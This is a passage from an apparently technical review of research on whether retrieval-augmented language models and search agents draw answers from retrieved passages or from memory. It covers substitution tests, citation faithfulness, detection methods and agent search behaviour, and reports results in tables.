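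A change in the instructions reversed the result. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude then followed the false sentence in 7.6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 6.1% and Gemini in 11.8%. Rewording the question can have as large an effect. In *Memory vs. Context?*, replacing the usual question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. The rate measured in a substitution test therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

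### Answers from memory in six open models

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report the largest recent measurement of this kind for retrieval systems. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for answers of a few sentences. Each model received 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages, and two sample answers showing how to cite passages. The researchers edited only numbers, mostly years, which they usually shifted by 18 to 40 years. Between 542 and 613 of each model's answers contained a number they could edit. The table gives the share of decided cases in which the model repeated the original number.

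| Model | From memory | 95% interval | Cases from memory / decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 6 / 498 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 27 / 417 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 38 / 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 / 426 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 56 / 420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 70 / 446 |

The rate rises with size within the Qwen family, although the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. The intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size.

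Larger models can also recall more facts, which could explain part of the rise. In the substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory on 13.2% of the 220 claims for which it could produce the original number closed-book, and on 2.9% of the 205 for which it could not. A larger model has more claims of the first kind, so its overall rate would be higher even if its rate on each kind were the same. Comparing models only on facts they can all recall would separate the two effects.

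The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were lower on two other datasets, at 4.5% on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 2.4% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. These rates are based on four and three cases respectively, because few of the answers contained a suitable number. The study also doesn't cover names, which make up a large share of answers in open-domain question answering.

The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference to the rate, which was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten. Adding sample answers to the prompt raised it from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the samples teach the model to cite more, and so give it more chances to make a wrong claim. But citing more would explain a larger number of memory-based claims better than a larger share of them, so the cause remains unclear.

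### How far the edit moves the fact

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes to the dates.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The same model appears to rely on memory more than three times as often when the false date is further off. The answer prior helps explain this, because the passages have to overcome the lead the true year already has based on the question alone. Suppose a reader, before it processes any passages, assigns a probability of 0.60 to the true year, 0.01 to a year slightly off, and 0.00001 to a year in the wrong century. To make the false year more likely than the true one, the passages must raise its probability relative to the true year's by a factor of more than 60 in the first case and more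 than 60,000 in the second. Passages with the same influence could therefore be enough to change the answer in the first case but not in the second.

A reader that rejects an implausible edit may therefore have read the passage and discounted it, which is often what a user would want. For example, Abbas and colleagues attribute to memory an answer that dates the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, although the edited passages put it in 1866. A historian given the same passages would also have answered 1037. Their program treats numbers below 1600 as quantities and multiplies them, so it can move very old dates by centuries.

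*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had already shown this effect by editing the same fact in several ways. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which is 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45, but answered 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. Over 1,294 questions on drugs, sports records, news, dates, names and places, models adopted the false value less often the further it was from the truth.

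A series like this also gives a rough upper limit on how often a reader ignores its passages. Such a reader would repeat the true value whatever the size of the edit, so the tightest limit comes from the smallest edits, where Qwen2.5-7B repeated the true value 4.6% of the time. The rate is about 12 points higher with the largest edits, and most of that increase must come from answers that depended on which false date was in the passages. Even the 4.6% may include some justified rejections of the passages, because a model can be confident enough of a year to reject one that is only three years off. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures "resistance to contradicting evidence", and that this matches provenance only when the false value is plausible.

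Distance in years is only a rough measure of plausibility. *Task Matters* (2025) defines plausibility as agreement with real-world or commonsense knowledge and consistency with basic logic. It uses a language model to write more and less plausible versions of the same contradiction. Random substitutes can fail both criteria. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Llama 4 Maverick rejected a false statement that the father of Rand Paul, a living American senator, was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. It also rejected one that named a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

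Testing a reader only on false passages can also be misleading. A reader that ignores all passages gets a perfect score if the tester rewards rejecting them, and so does a reader that copies everything if the tester rewards following them, as in a provenance test. Wu and colleagues therefore included cases where the model was wrong and the passage right. Claude Opus, a leading model at the time, kept its correct answer against 58.5% of false passages and adopted the correct answer from 90.1% of accurate ones. GPT-4o adopted the correct answer from 90.3% of accurate passages but kept its correct answer against only 32.7% of false ones.

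### True values left in the input

Abbas and colleagues made a mistake in the first run of their test. Their program replaced the number in each passage's text but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have taken the year from the title, but the program classified the answer as coming from memory.

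They discovered this by comparing the program's labels with blind human judgements. The two disagreed on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of the titles. Depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in the title or the question in 31% to 95% of the cases first attributed to memory. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles as well and dropped cases in which the question itself contained the value. On ASQA, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

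Before the correction, the rates on all three datasets were between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this similarity for a stable finding. Any substitution test that gives the reader passage titles could have the same problem, and fusion-in-decoder readers normally receive them.

Finding values by string matching causes smaller errors. The program matched "1982" inside "1982-83" and took "000" out of "4,000". Removing all the affected cases lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

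Other clues are harder to remove. The passage about Taiwan still dates the declaration of war to April 1917, which fits Germany but not Taiwan. Jeripity Venkata argues that when one name is swapped, the rest of the passage remains consistent with the original, and that models can use this as a cue that something is wrong. In *Memory vs. Context?*, all 31 models followed a false claim more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated it than when a bare sentence stated it, by a median of 19 points. This result fits Jeripity Venkata's explanation, but the longer passage also repeats the claim and adds detail, so consistency may not be the only reason.

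### Undecided replies and objections

Between 19% and 24% of the edited cases in *Cited but Unused* produced a reply with neither the true nor the false value. Abbas and colleagues left these cases out of their rates. This does not bias the rates if reliance on memory is as common in these cases as in the rest, but there is no way to check that from the replies.

Qwen2.5-14B also often gave a kind of reply that the original classification had no place for. It reported the edited value, added the true one and remarked that the source seemed to be wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the date in the edited passages, December 20, 2029, and noted that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Its 545 or so edited cases break down as follows:

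| Reply from Qwen2.5-14B | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False value, no objection | 224 | 41% |
| False value, with an objection | 140 | 26% |
| True value | 56 | 10% |
| Undecided | about 125 | 23% |

The published rate of 13.3% counts the objections as following the passages. Excluding them raises the rate to 20.0%. If every undecided case came from memory, memory would account for about a third of all the edited cases. The choice of denominator changes the rate by more than most of the models differ from each other.

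Almost all the objections came from this model. Llama produced five, Qwen2.5-7B one and the smaller Qwen models none. About four fifths of the objections involved an ordinary year that was wrong only given what the model had learned, so impossible future dates don't explain them. The model produced objections in 43 cases with the smallest edits, 140 with the standard ones and 193 with the largest.

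People don't agree on how to classify these replies either. Three annotators judged 120 of the model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was automatically labeled as following the passages, but the annotators judged that it came from memory. Most of those 18 answers were objections. Both readings are reasonable, because the model used both sources and made that clear. This is probably the best kind of reply for a user, but it earns no credit on a test with only two outcomes.

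### Wrong memories and real documents

Most substitution tests contradict a model's correct answers, whereas retrieval is ordinarily meant to correct wrong ones. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the ordinary case with real, unedited documents in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six datasets closed-book and kept the questions that the models got wrong. They then removed cases where the answer didn't really conflict with the document, such as when it was merely too broad, and asked the remaining questions again with a document that contained the correct answer. In one example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera.

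The models repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer in 77.0% of cases on average and a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Many of these different answers were not real errors. In a hand check of 100 from a larger model, 42 were in the wrong format, and 23 were correct answers that the dataset omitted or mislabelled.

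Scoring also greatly affected the main result. Kortukov and colleagues used a trained model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. When they used exact match instead and skipped the filtering, Llama2-7B seemed to keep its wrong answer in 2.1% to 9.2% of cases, up from 0.4% to 3.4%. Exact match marks a correct answer as wrong if its form isn't listed, so a model that repeats such an answer appears to be repeating an error.

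The remaining failures tended to occur when the model's wrong remembered answer also appeared in the document. In those cases, Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 points more likely to repeat that answer, depending on the dataset. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. In one example, the question was who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the model's closed-book answer was Beyoncé. According to the document, Coldplay headlined the show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests.

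They tried to confirm the cause with two further experiments. In the first, they masked the wrong answer in the document. The models repeated it slightly less often, but rarely became more accurate and usually made a different mistake. Some of these documents may be hard to read because they name several people who could fit the question. In the second experiment, they added the wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of SQuAD cases, up from 0.4%.

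The second experiment lacks an important control. Niu and colleagues found that even random words become more likely once they appear in a prompt, so the increase could come from the mention alone. Adding a wrong answer that the model had not given closed-book would show how much memory contributes. A strong prior and a mention probably reinforce each other, since a mention that multiplies an answer's probability by 10 matters far more if the answer starts at 0.05 than at 0.00005.

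### What artificial edits leave out

Artificial edits probably exaggerate the problem, as the low rates with real documents suggest, but the two kinds of test differ in more than realism. Models tend to assign lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, and Wu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to adopt the passage's answer when it gave its own a low probability. The models Kortukov and colleagues tested may have changed their answers so readily because they had given those answers low probability.

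Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the edits themselves matter. Their reader kept the original answer less often when the competing answer came from an outdated source or another interpretation of the question than when it was drawn at random. Some developers also train readers on edited passages, as Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) did in *DisentQA*. Such readers can learn to handle edits in particular, so a low memorisation rate may not carry over to real conflicts.

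*MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar names and other details in a document but keeps the document's structure, the question and the steps needed to answer it the same. Comparing results on the original and edited versions shows how much familiarity helps or hurts. For questions that require reasoning, this is more useful than swapping the answer, because the answer isn't a single value.

None of these tests covers facts that have changed since the model was trained, the case that matters most in practice. A model may be as confident in an outdated fact as in a permanent one, whereas it was less confident in most of the wrong memories in Kortukov and colleagues' study. The new value is also plausible, unlike many artificial substitutes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to follow contrary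 text when a fact is changeable or disputed, and that these properties predict the effect better than the fact's popularity does. Tests that edit the release dates of old films may therefore understate the problem for questions about current office-holders.

A tester can build such cases from two copies of Wikipedia, one from before the model's training ended and one from after, by choosing questions whose answers differ between the copies. The tester then gives the reader passages from the newer copy and counts how often the reader gives the old answer. Chen and colleagues used copies from 2018 and 2021 in a related experiment on whether a system can learn to withhold an answer when its passages conflict. Their evaluation set had only 55 questions whose answers differed between the copies.

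## Why a supporting citation does not show that the passage was used

Counterfactual substitution requires edited passages and a second run, so only testers can use it. Users have to rely on citations. Many systems put a marker such as [2] after a statement. A user who opens passage 2 and finds the fact there will naturally assume the system took it from that passage.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two properties of a citation. It is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. It is faithful if the passage also influenced the statement. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the system answers "Berlin". One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The citation could come about in three ways:

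- The model takes the answer from the first document and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model already knows the answer and cites the first document because it agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
- The model already knows the answer and cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. If the passage supports the answer, the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from it.

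The usual automatic check on citations can't show whether a system used the cited passage or produced the statement without it. The check gives the passage and the statement to an entailment model, which estimates whether the passage implies the statement. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the result is too. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for something to cite. Their citations can pass the check every time, although the cited passages had no part in the answer.

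Influence also comes in degrees. If a reader gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 from the question alone and 0.99 with the document, the document had some influence, but the answer would have been the same without it. The definition sets no threshold, and Wallat and colleagues accept that it is somewhat abstract.

### Planting words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding an irrelevant document should not affect it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They used Natural Questions, with five passages per question:

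1. Ask the model for an answer with citations.
2. Take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. Ask again and check whether the model now cites the altered document for the phrase.

The model did so in 12% of cases when the altered document was a random one, 57% when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. The 12% is 116 of the 936 answers that repeated the original phrase. Out of all 1,344 questions in that condition, it would be 8.6%.

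Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

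When words were planted in retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited, the citation moved for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other datasets. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model, with rewards for correct answers. These agents did no better when given the same passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked, the same input without the planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. When a citation for any statement counts, the model cited between 79% and 90% of these passages after planting. It cited all of them without planting, because they were selected for having been cited, so the high rate doesn't show that planting had an effect. When only citations for the planted statement count, the rate falls to between 10.6%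 and 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations in this stricter way, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

The prompts may explain much of the gap between 57% and 14%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered passage. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add a citation without dropping the original. The models and scoring also differed.

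Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, even when the rest of the passage is unrelated to the statement. They don't show that the answer came from memory, because the passage about Ledger was in the input both times, and the model could have read the answer there and then attached the wrong marker. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the altered passage does contain the statement's words after planting, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages.

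The planting test can also miss post-rationalisation. A model that answers from memory and then picks the passage that best supports its answer will ignore the planted words and pass. The test therefore measures how a model chooses its citations, and there is no reason to expect its rate to match the one from substitution, which measures where a model gets its answers.

### How one model decides to cite

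In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B to see what triggers a citation. They gave the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each with one document that stated either the answer or a similar fact about something else. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

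They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see which of them change the output. Here the output was the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the difference between the model's scores for the bracket and the full stop in one of three runs, which are the patched run, the run with the irrelevant document, and the run with the relevant document. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

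The most telling result is that copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text is the same in both runs. An early layer apparently marks that the document and the question name the same thing, and later layers pass this on. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and depends heavily on matching names.

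This fits the planting results, but the evidence for a separate process is incomplete. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their irrelevant documents also differed from the relevant ones mainly in the names they contained, so the model could tell them apart by matching names alone. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would better test whether the model checks anything besides names.

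Amplifying the identified components by 20% also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. If a developer can add citations while barely changing the answers, a citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

A model can draw on memory and still cite correctly. *FACTUM* (2026) reports that strong activity in a model's feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, correlates with correct citations. A model that has stored a fact may be better at recognising a passage that supports it.

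### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues used their substitution test to label claims as coming from memory or from the passages, then checked whether other methods could recover the labels without a second, edited run. Checking whether a claim has a citation does not help, because in the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had one, about the same as for claims from the passages.

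They compared the methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A value of 1 means that the method always scores the claim from memory higher, and 0.5 is chance.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
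|---|---|
| Effect of the passages on the model's predictions at the disputed token | 0.79 |
| The same effect over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| Margin between the likelihoods of the remembered and retrieved answers | 0.46 |

The entailment check had a mean of 0.514, and three other entailment models did little better. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result. When they restricted the check to the cited passage, that passage had been edited. For the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory, it never contained the value the model had given. A competent check should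 therefore have caught nearly all of them, but the average entailment score was higher for claims from memory (0.329) than for claims from the passages (0.214).

The entailment model therefore did not detect a wrong date in a passage on the right subject. Better entailment models could detect such errors, but they would still accept an answer generated from memory if its citation is correct.

### Why deletion gives a weak signal

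A common way to estimate a passage's influence is to remove it and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. In this comparison, that method averaged only about 0.61. ContextCite, a published method that removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.507 on the one model where Abbas and colleagues ran it.

One reason is that the same fact often appears more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents where, for example, a sentence repeats a number from a chart. They took questions a model had answered correctly and masked either the location annotators had marked as the source or every location found for the fact.

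| Model | Still correct, one source masked | Still correct, all known copies masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

A tester who masked only the marked source would conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol hardly needed the document. In fact, about 41% of its answers survived that test but failed once the other copies were gone. (Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions.)

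Passages can also depend on one another. Jain and Vedam (2026) found in *CUE-R* that, for questions that need two supporting passages, removing both did far more damage than removing either one. Testing passages one at a time misses this joint effect.

Removing more text solves only part of the problem. As Yuan and colleagues point out, masking one location shows whether the model needed that location, and masking every copy shows whether it needed the fact to be in the document. If two passages state the same fact, no combination of deletions shows which one the model used. Deletion also can't show whether the model used a passage or its memory when either would have been enough.

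### What the model knew and what it used

The best methods in the comparison run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the token that carries the disputed fact, such as the date in "The Seljuk Empire began in 1037". One version measures how much the passages change the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions there. If they change it very little, the method treats the answer as likely to have come from memory. Measuring the effect over the whole sentence dilutes it, because most of the other words are predictable even without the passages.

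This is close to the log ratio, and the log ratio at the disputed token does almost as well. However, most of the information comes from the prior, so the detector is mostly finding claims that the model could have made from memory. Across all models except the smallest, which had only six claims from memory, the log ratio has a mean AUROC of 0.757, while the token's log-probability without the passages has 0.752 on its own. With the passages in the input, that log-probability is close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.457 and 0.576.

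In the substitution test, however, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passage even on claims that it could have made closed-book. On these claims, the entropy method had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.776 overall. Its AUROC was 0.812 on claims that the model could not make closed-book, although only about six of those came from memory. The method is therefore weakest on facts that the model could have taken from either source, which is where it matters most.

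The method also must be told which token to examine. When Abbas and colleagues instead used it to score every number in an answer and took the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Methods that examine a model's internal states may do better, but they have the same difficulty. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the answer from the passage for facts that a model had already learned, and left it in for facts that the model hadn't learned. Each answer so had only one possible source, and the best classifier identified that source with an F1 of 0.96.

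One classifier that attributes answers to either the passage or the model's memory dropped to an accuracy of 0.724 when the right answer was inserted into an unrelated passage, so that the model had to rely on memory. When both the passage and memory could supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Models may well rely on the passage more often than on memory, but this figure can't be checked because nobody knows the true source of those answers. The classifier may be detecting that a supporting passage was available rather than that the model used it.

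In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues compare a model's internal states with and without a document to detect whether the document was in its training data. Their method achieves an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. They stress that it does not identify the source of any particular answer. A model may have seen a document in training and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt.

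One could also ask the model directly. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The experiments covered only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, which was the document if it stated the answer and the model's own knowledge if the document was irrelevant.

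To find out what the reports depend on, Afendulev and colleagues edited the internal values that a model stores as it processes text. Removing or replacing the stored values for the document after the model had answered changed none of the reports. Copying the stored values for the question and answer from a run with a supporting document into a run with an irrelevant one changed every report, although the wording of the question and answer stayed the same.

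The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering, not only on a fresh comparison of the answer with the document. In two of the models, changing the stored values in a similar way *during* answering often changed which source supplied the answer, so the stored information is somewhat connected to actual use. But Afendulev and colleagues could not determine whether it records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. A user would want that distinction for "Paris", which the models can give without the document.

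### When to flag a citation

Even an imperfect detector could be useful for warning users about suspicious citations. Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on precision, which here means the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and on the cost of each type of error. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed case cost c. With precision p, an average flag saves p × c by catching a real case and costs 1 − p in false alarms. It is worth raising if

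p × c > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + c)

Suppose a detector flags 100 claims and 30 of them came from memory. If each correct flag gains c points and each wrong flag loses 1, the net result is 30c − 70, which is a loss of 40 points when c is 1 and a gain of 20 when c is 3.

| Cost of a missed case (c) | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

The best precision Abbas and colleagues achieved was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so if a false flag is as harmful as a missed case, flagging did more harm than good on every model. An AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 can still give such low precision because claims from memory are rare. Even a detector that ranks most pairs correctly will flag more sound claims than claims from memory.

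At a precision of 0.45, flagging is worthwhile once a missed case is weighted more than about 1.2 times as heavily as a false flag. With this ratio, c, set to 3, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for two other models and not at all for the remaining three.

The right value of c depends on the type of missed case. If the cited passage supports the statement, the user can still verify the statement there, so being wrong about where it came from may do little harm. If the passage contradicts the statement, as in the substitution test, a missed case could be harmful, for example when a model gives an outdated drug dose and cites the new guideline. The user could catch that error by comparing the statement with the passage, without knowing where the answer came from.

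## Search agents that already suspect the answer

A reader has to work with the passages it receives, but a search agent chooses what to look for. It reasons about the question, sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, perhaps opens a page, and repeats these steps until it answers or reaches a limit. At step t it writes a query uₜ based on the question and everything it has read so far, and the tool returns the passages Dₜ:

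uₜ ~ π(u | q, D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁),  Dₜ = search(uₜ)

Here π gives the probability that the model writes each possible query. At the first step the agent has no passages, so the query depends only on the question and the model's priors. The answer prior can therefore affect both which passages the agent finds and how it reads them.

Suppose a question describes a film without naming it, and the agent suspects film A when the right answer is film B. It searches for A together with one of the clues and gets five pages about A. The log ratio would show that these passages raised A's probability, and removing them might well change the answer. Both tests would suggest that the agent relied on evidence, but it only found that evidence because it already suspected A.

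Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested how an initial guess affects retrieval by putting a hesitant one into the conversation before the agent began to search. They used 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 hard search questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human labels identify the supporting documents that contain each answer, called gold documents. With no guess, Qwen3.5 found 50.4% of the gold documents and Nemotron 3 Nano found 24.6%. A correct guess raised these shares to 57.9% and 35.2%. With a wrong guess, the shares were 51.4% and 31.4%, no lower than with no guess.

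### Answering BrowseComp from memory

*LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, is the fullest study of how much search agents can answer before searching. Its first test used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. One requires naming a school based on events it held in 2002 and 2003. With no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. Across six models and four difficult benchmarks, the closed-book average on this measure was 38.9%.

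Success within four attempts is a generous measure because one correct answer in four counts as much as four, so MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5% could reflect an average accuracy as low as 11%. Search tools raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points to 73.0%, and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to 69.8%. The two agents score similarly with search, but the closed-book score is 61% of MiniMax's total and only 29% of DeepSeek's.

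### Searching without the supporting documents

For the second test, the researchers built a search index from the BrowseComp-Plus documents but left out every supporting document, so the index held only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table shows success within four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
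| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that could not find the evidence than with no search tool. The researchers conclude that agents guess from memory and search mainly to confirm the guess, a pattern they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

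The result fits only part of that description. An agent that trusted its memory would keep its correct answers when the search found nothing, so its score would stay near 26%. These agents lost about three quarters of their correct answers. They may have believed something false because of the hard negatives, or withheld guesses they couldn't confirm.

The prompts make the second explanation plausible. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, whereas the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. *LiveBrowseComp* reports only the correct answers for this test, so it is unclear how many of the other runs gave a wrong answer and how many gave none. The default prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Kimi models had a different one and scored lowest.

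A useful control would keep the prompt and the search tool but fill the index with documents on unrelated subjects. If the scores recovered to about 26%, the hard negatives must have misled the agents. If they stayed near 6%, fruitless searching would be enough to make agents give up correct guesses, whatever the documents contained. Another run with the search prompt but no tool would show how much of the loss comes from the prompt.

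*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) ran a similar control on other models. It replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. Depending on the condition, the document was useful, irrelevant, or on topic but full of false claims. The table gives results for GPT-5-mini, averaged over 200 HotpotQA and 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Reasoning effort | Correct, no search | Correct, irrelevant documents | Correct, false documents | Used up all searches, irrelevant documents |
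|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 32% | 31.2% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Medium | about 34% | 31.2% | 30.5% | 22.0% |
| High | about 35% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 70.0% |

At low and medium effort, the irrelevant documents lowered the model's score only slightly. At high effort its score fell by about 11 points, and in 70% of the runs with irrelevant documents it made all 100 permitted tool calls without answering. Fruitless searching can therefore keep an agent from answering correctly even when no passage misleads it. Some smaller agents were easier to mislead. DR-Tulu, which has 8 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer in 59.1% of runs with false documents and 33.8% with irrelevant ones.

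GPT-5-mini may have kept its answers because the questions were easy. Nearly all of its closed-book successes were on HotpotQA, and it is probably more confident in those answers than in any guess it would make on BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored only 2% closed-book. The larger models tested in *LiveBrowseComp*, given four attempts and told to guess, solved between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, although Rousseau and colleagues say that current models cannot answer them without documents. So a low closed-book score on a dataset applies only to the model and prompt that produced it.

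Pagadala and colleagues counted refusals directly, in an experiment without a search tool. They gave each of four models BrowseComp-Plus questions it had answered wrongly closed-book, this time with documents on the same topic that contained neither the right answer nor the model's earlier one. Gemma 4 had answered all 542 of its questions closed-book, but it declined to answer 383 of them when given these documents. Nemotron almost never declined. Refusals could therefore explain most of a fall like the one to 6.2% in a model like Gemma, but almost none of it in a model like Nemotron. However, none of the four models took the blocked-index test, and models may keep correct guesses more often than wrong ones.

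### Queries that start from a guess

The third test in *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from search results, and later in the search the share exceeded 60%. After a search returned supporting evidence, GLM 5.1 mentioned it within the next three rounds in only 24.7% of cases and DeepSeek v3.2 in 32.2%, with the other two models in between.

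Searching for a guess can be reasonable, just as someone who half remembers a film would start with its title. The share of these searches may rise later in a run because the agents still searching by then have found few leads. The low rate of document use is also less serious than it looks, because each question has about six supporting documents and an agent may need only some of them.

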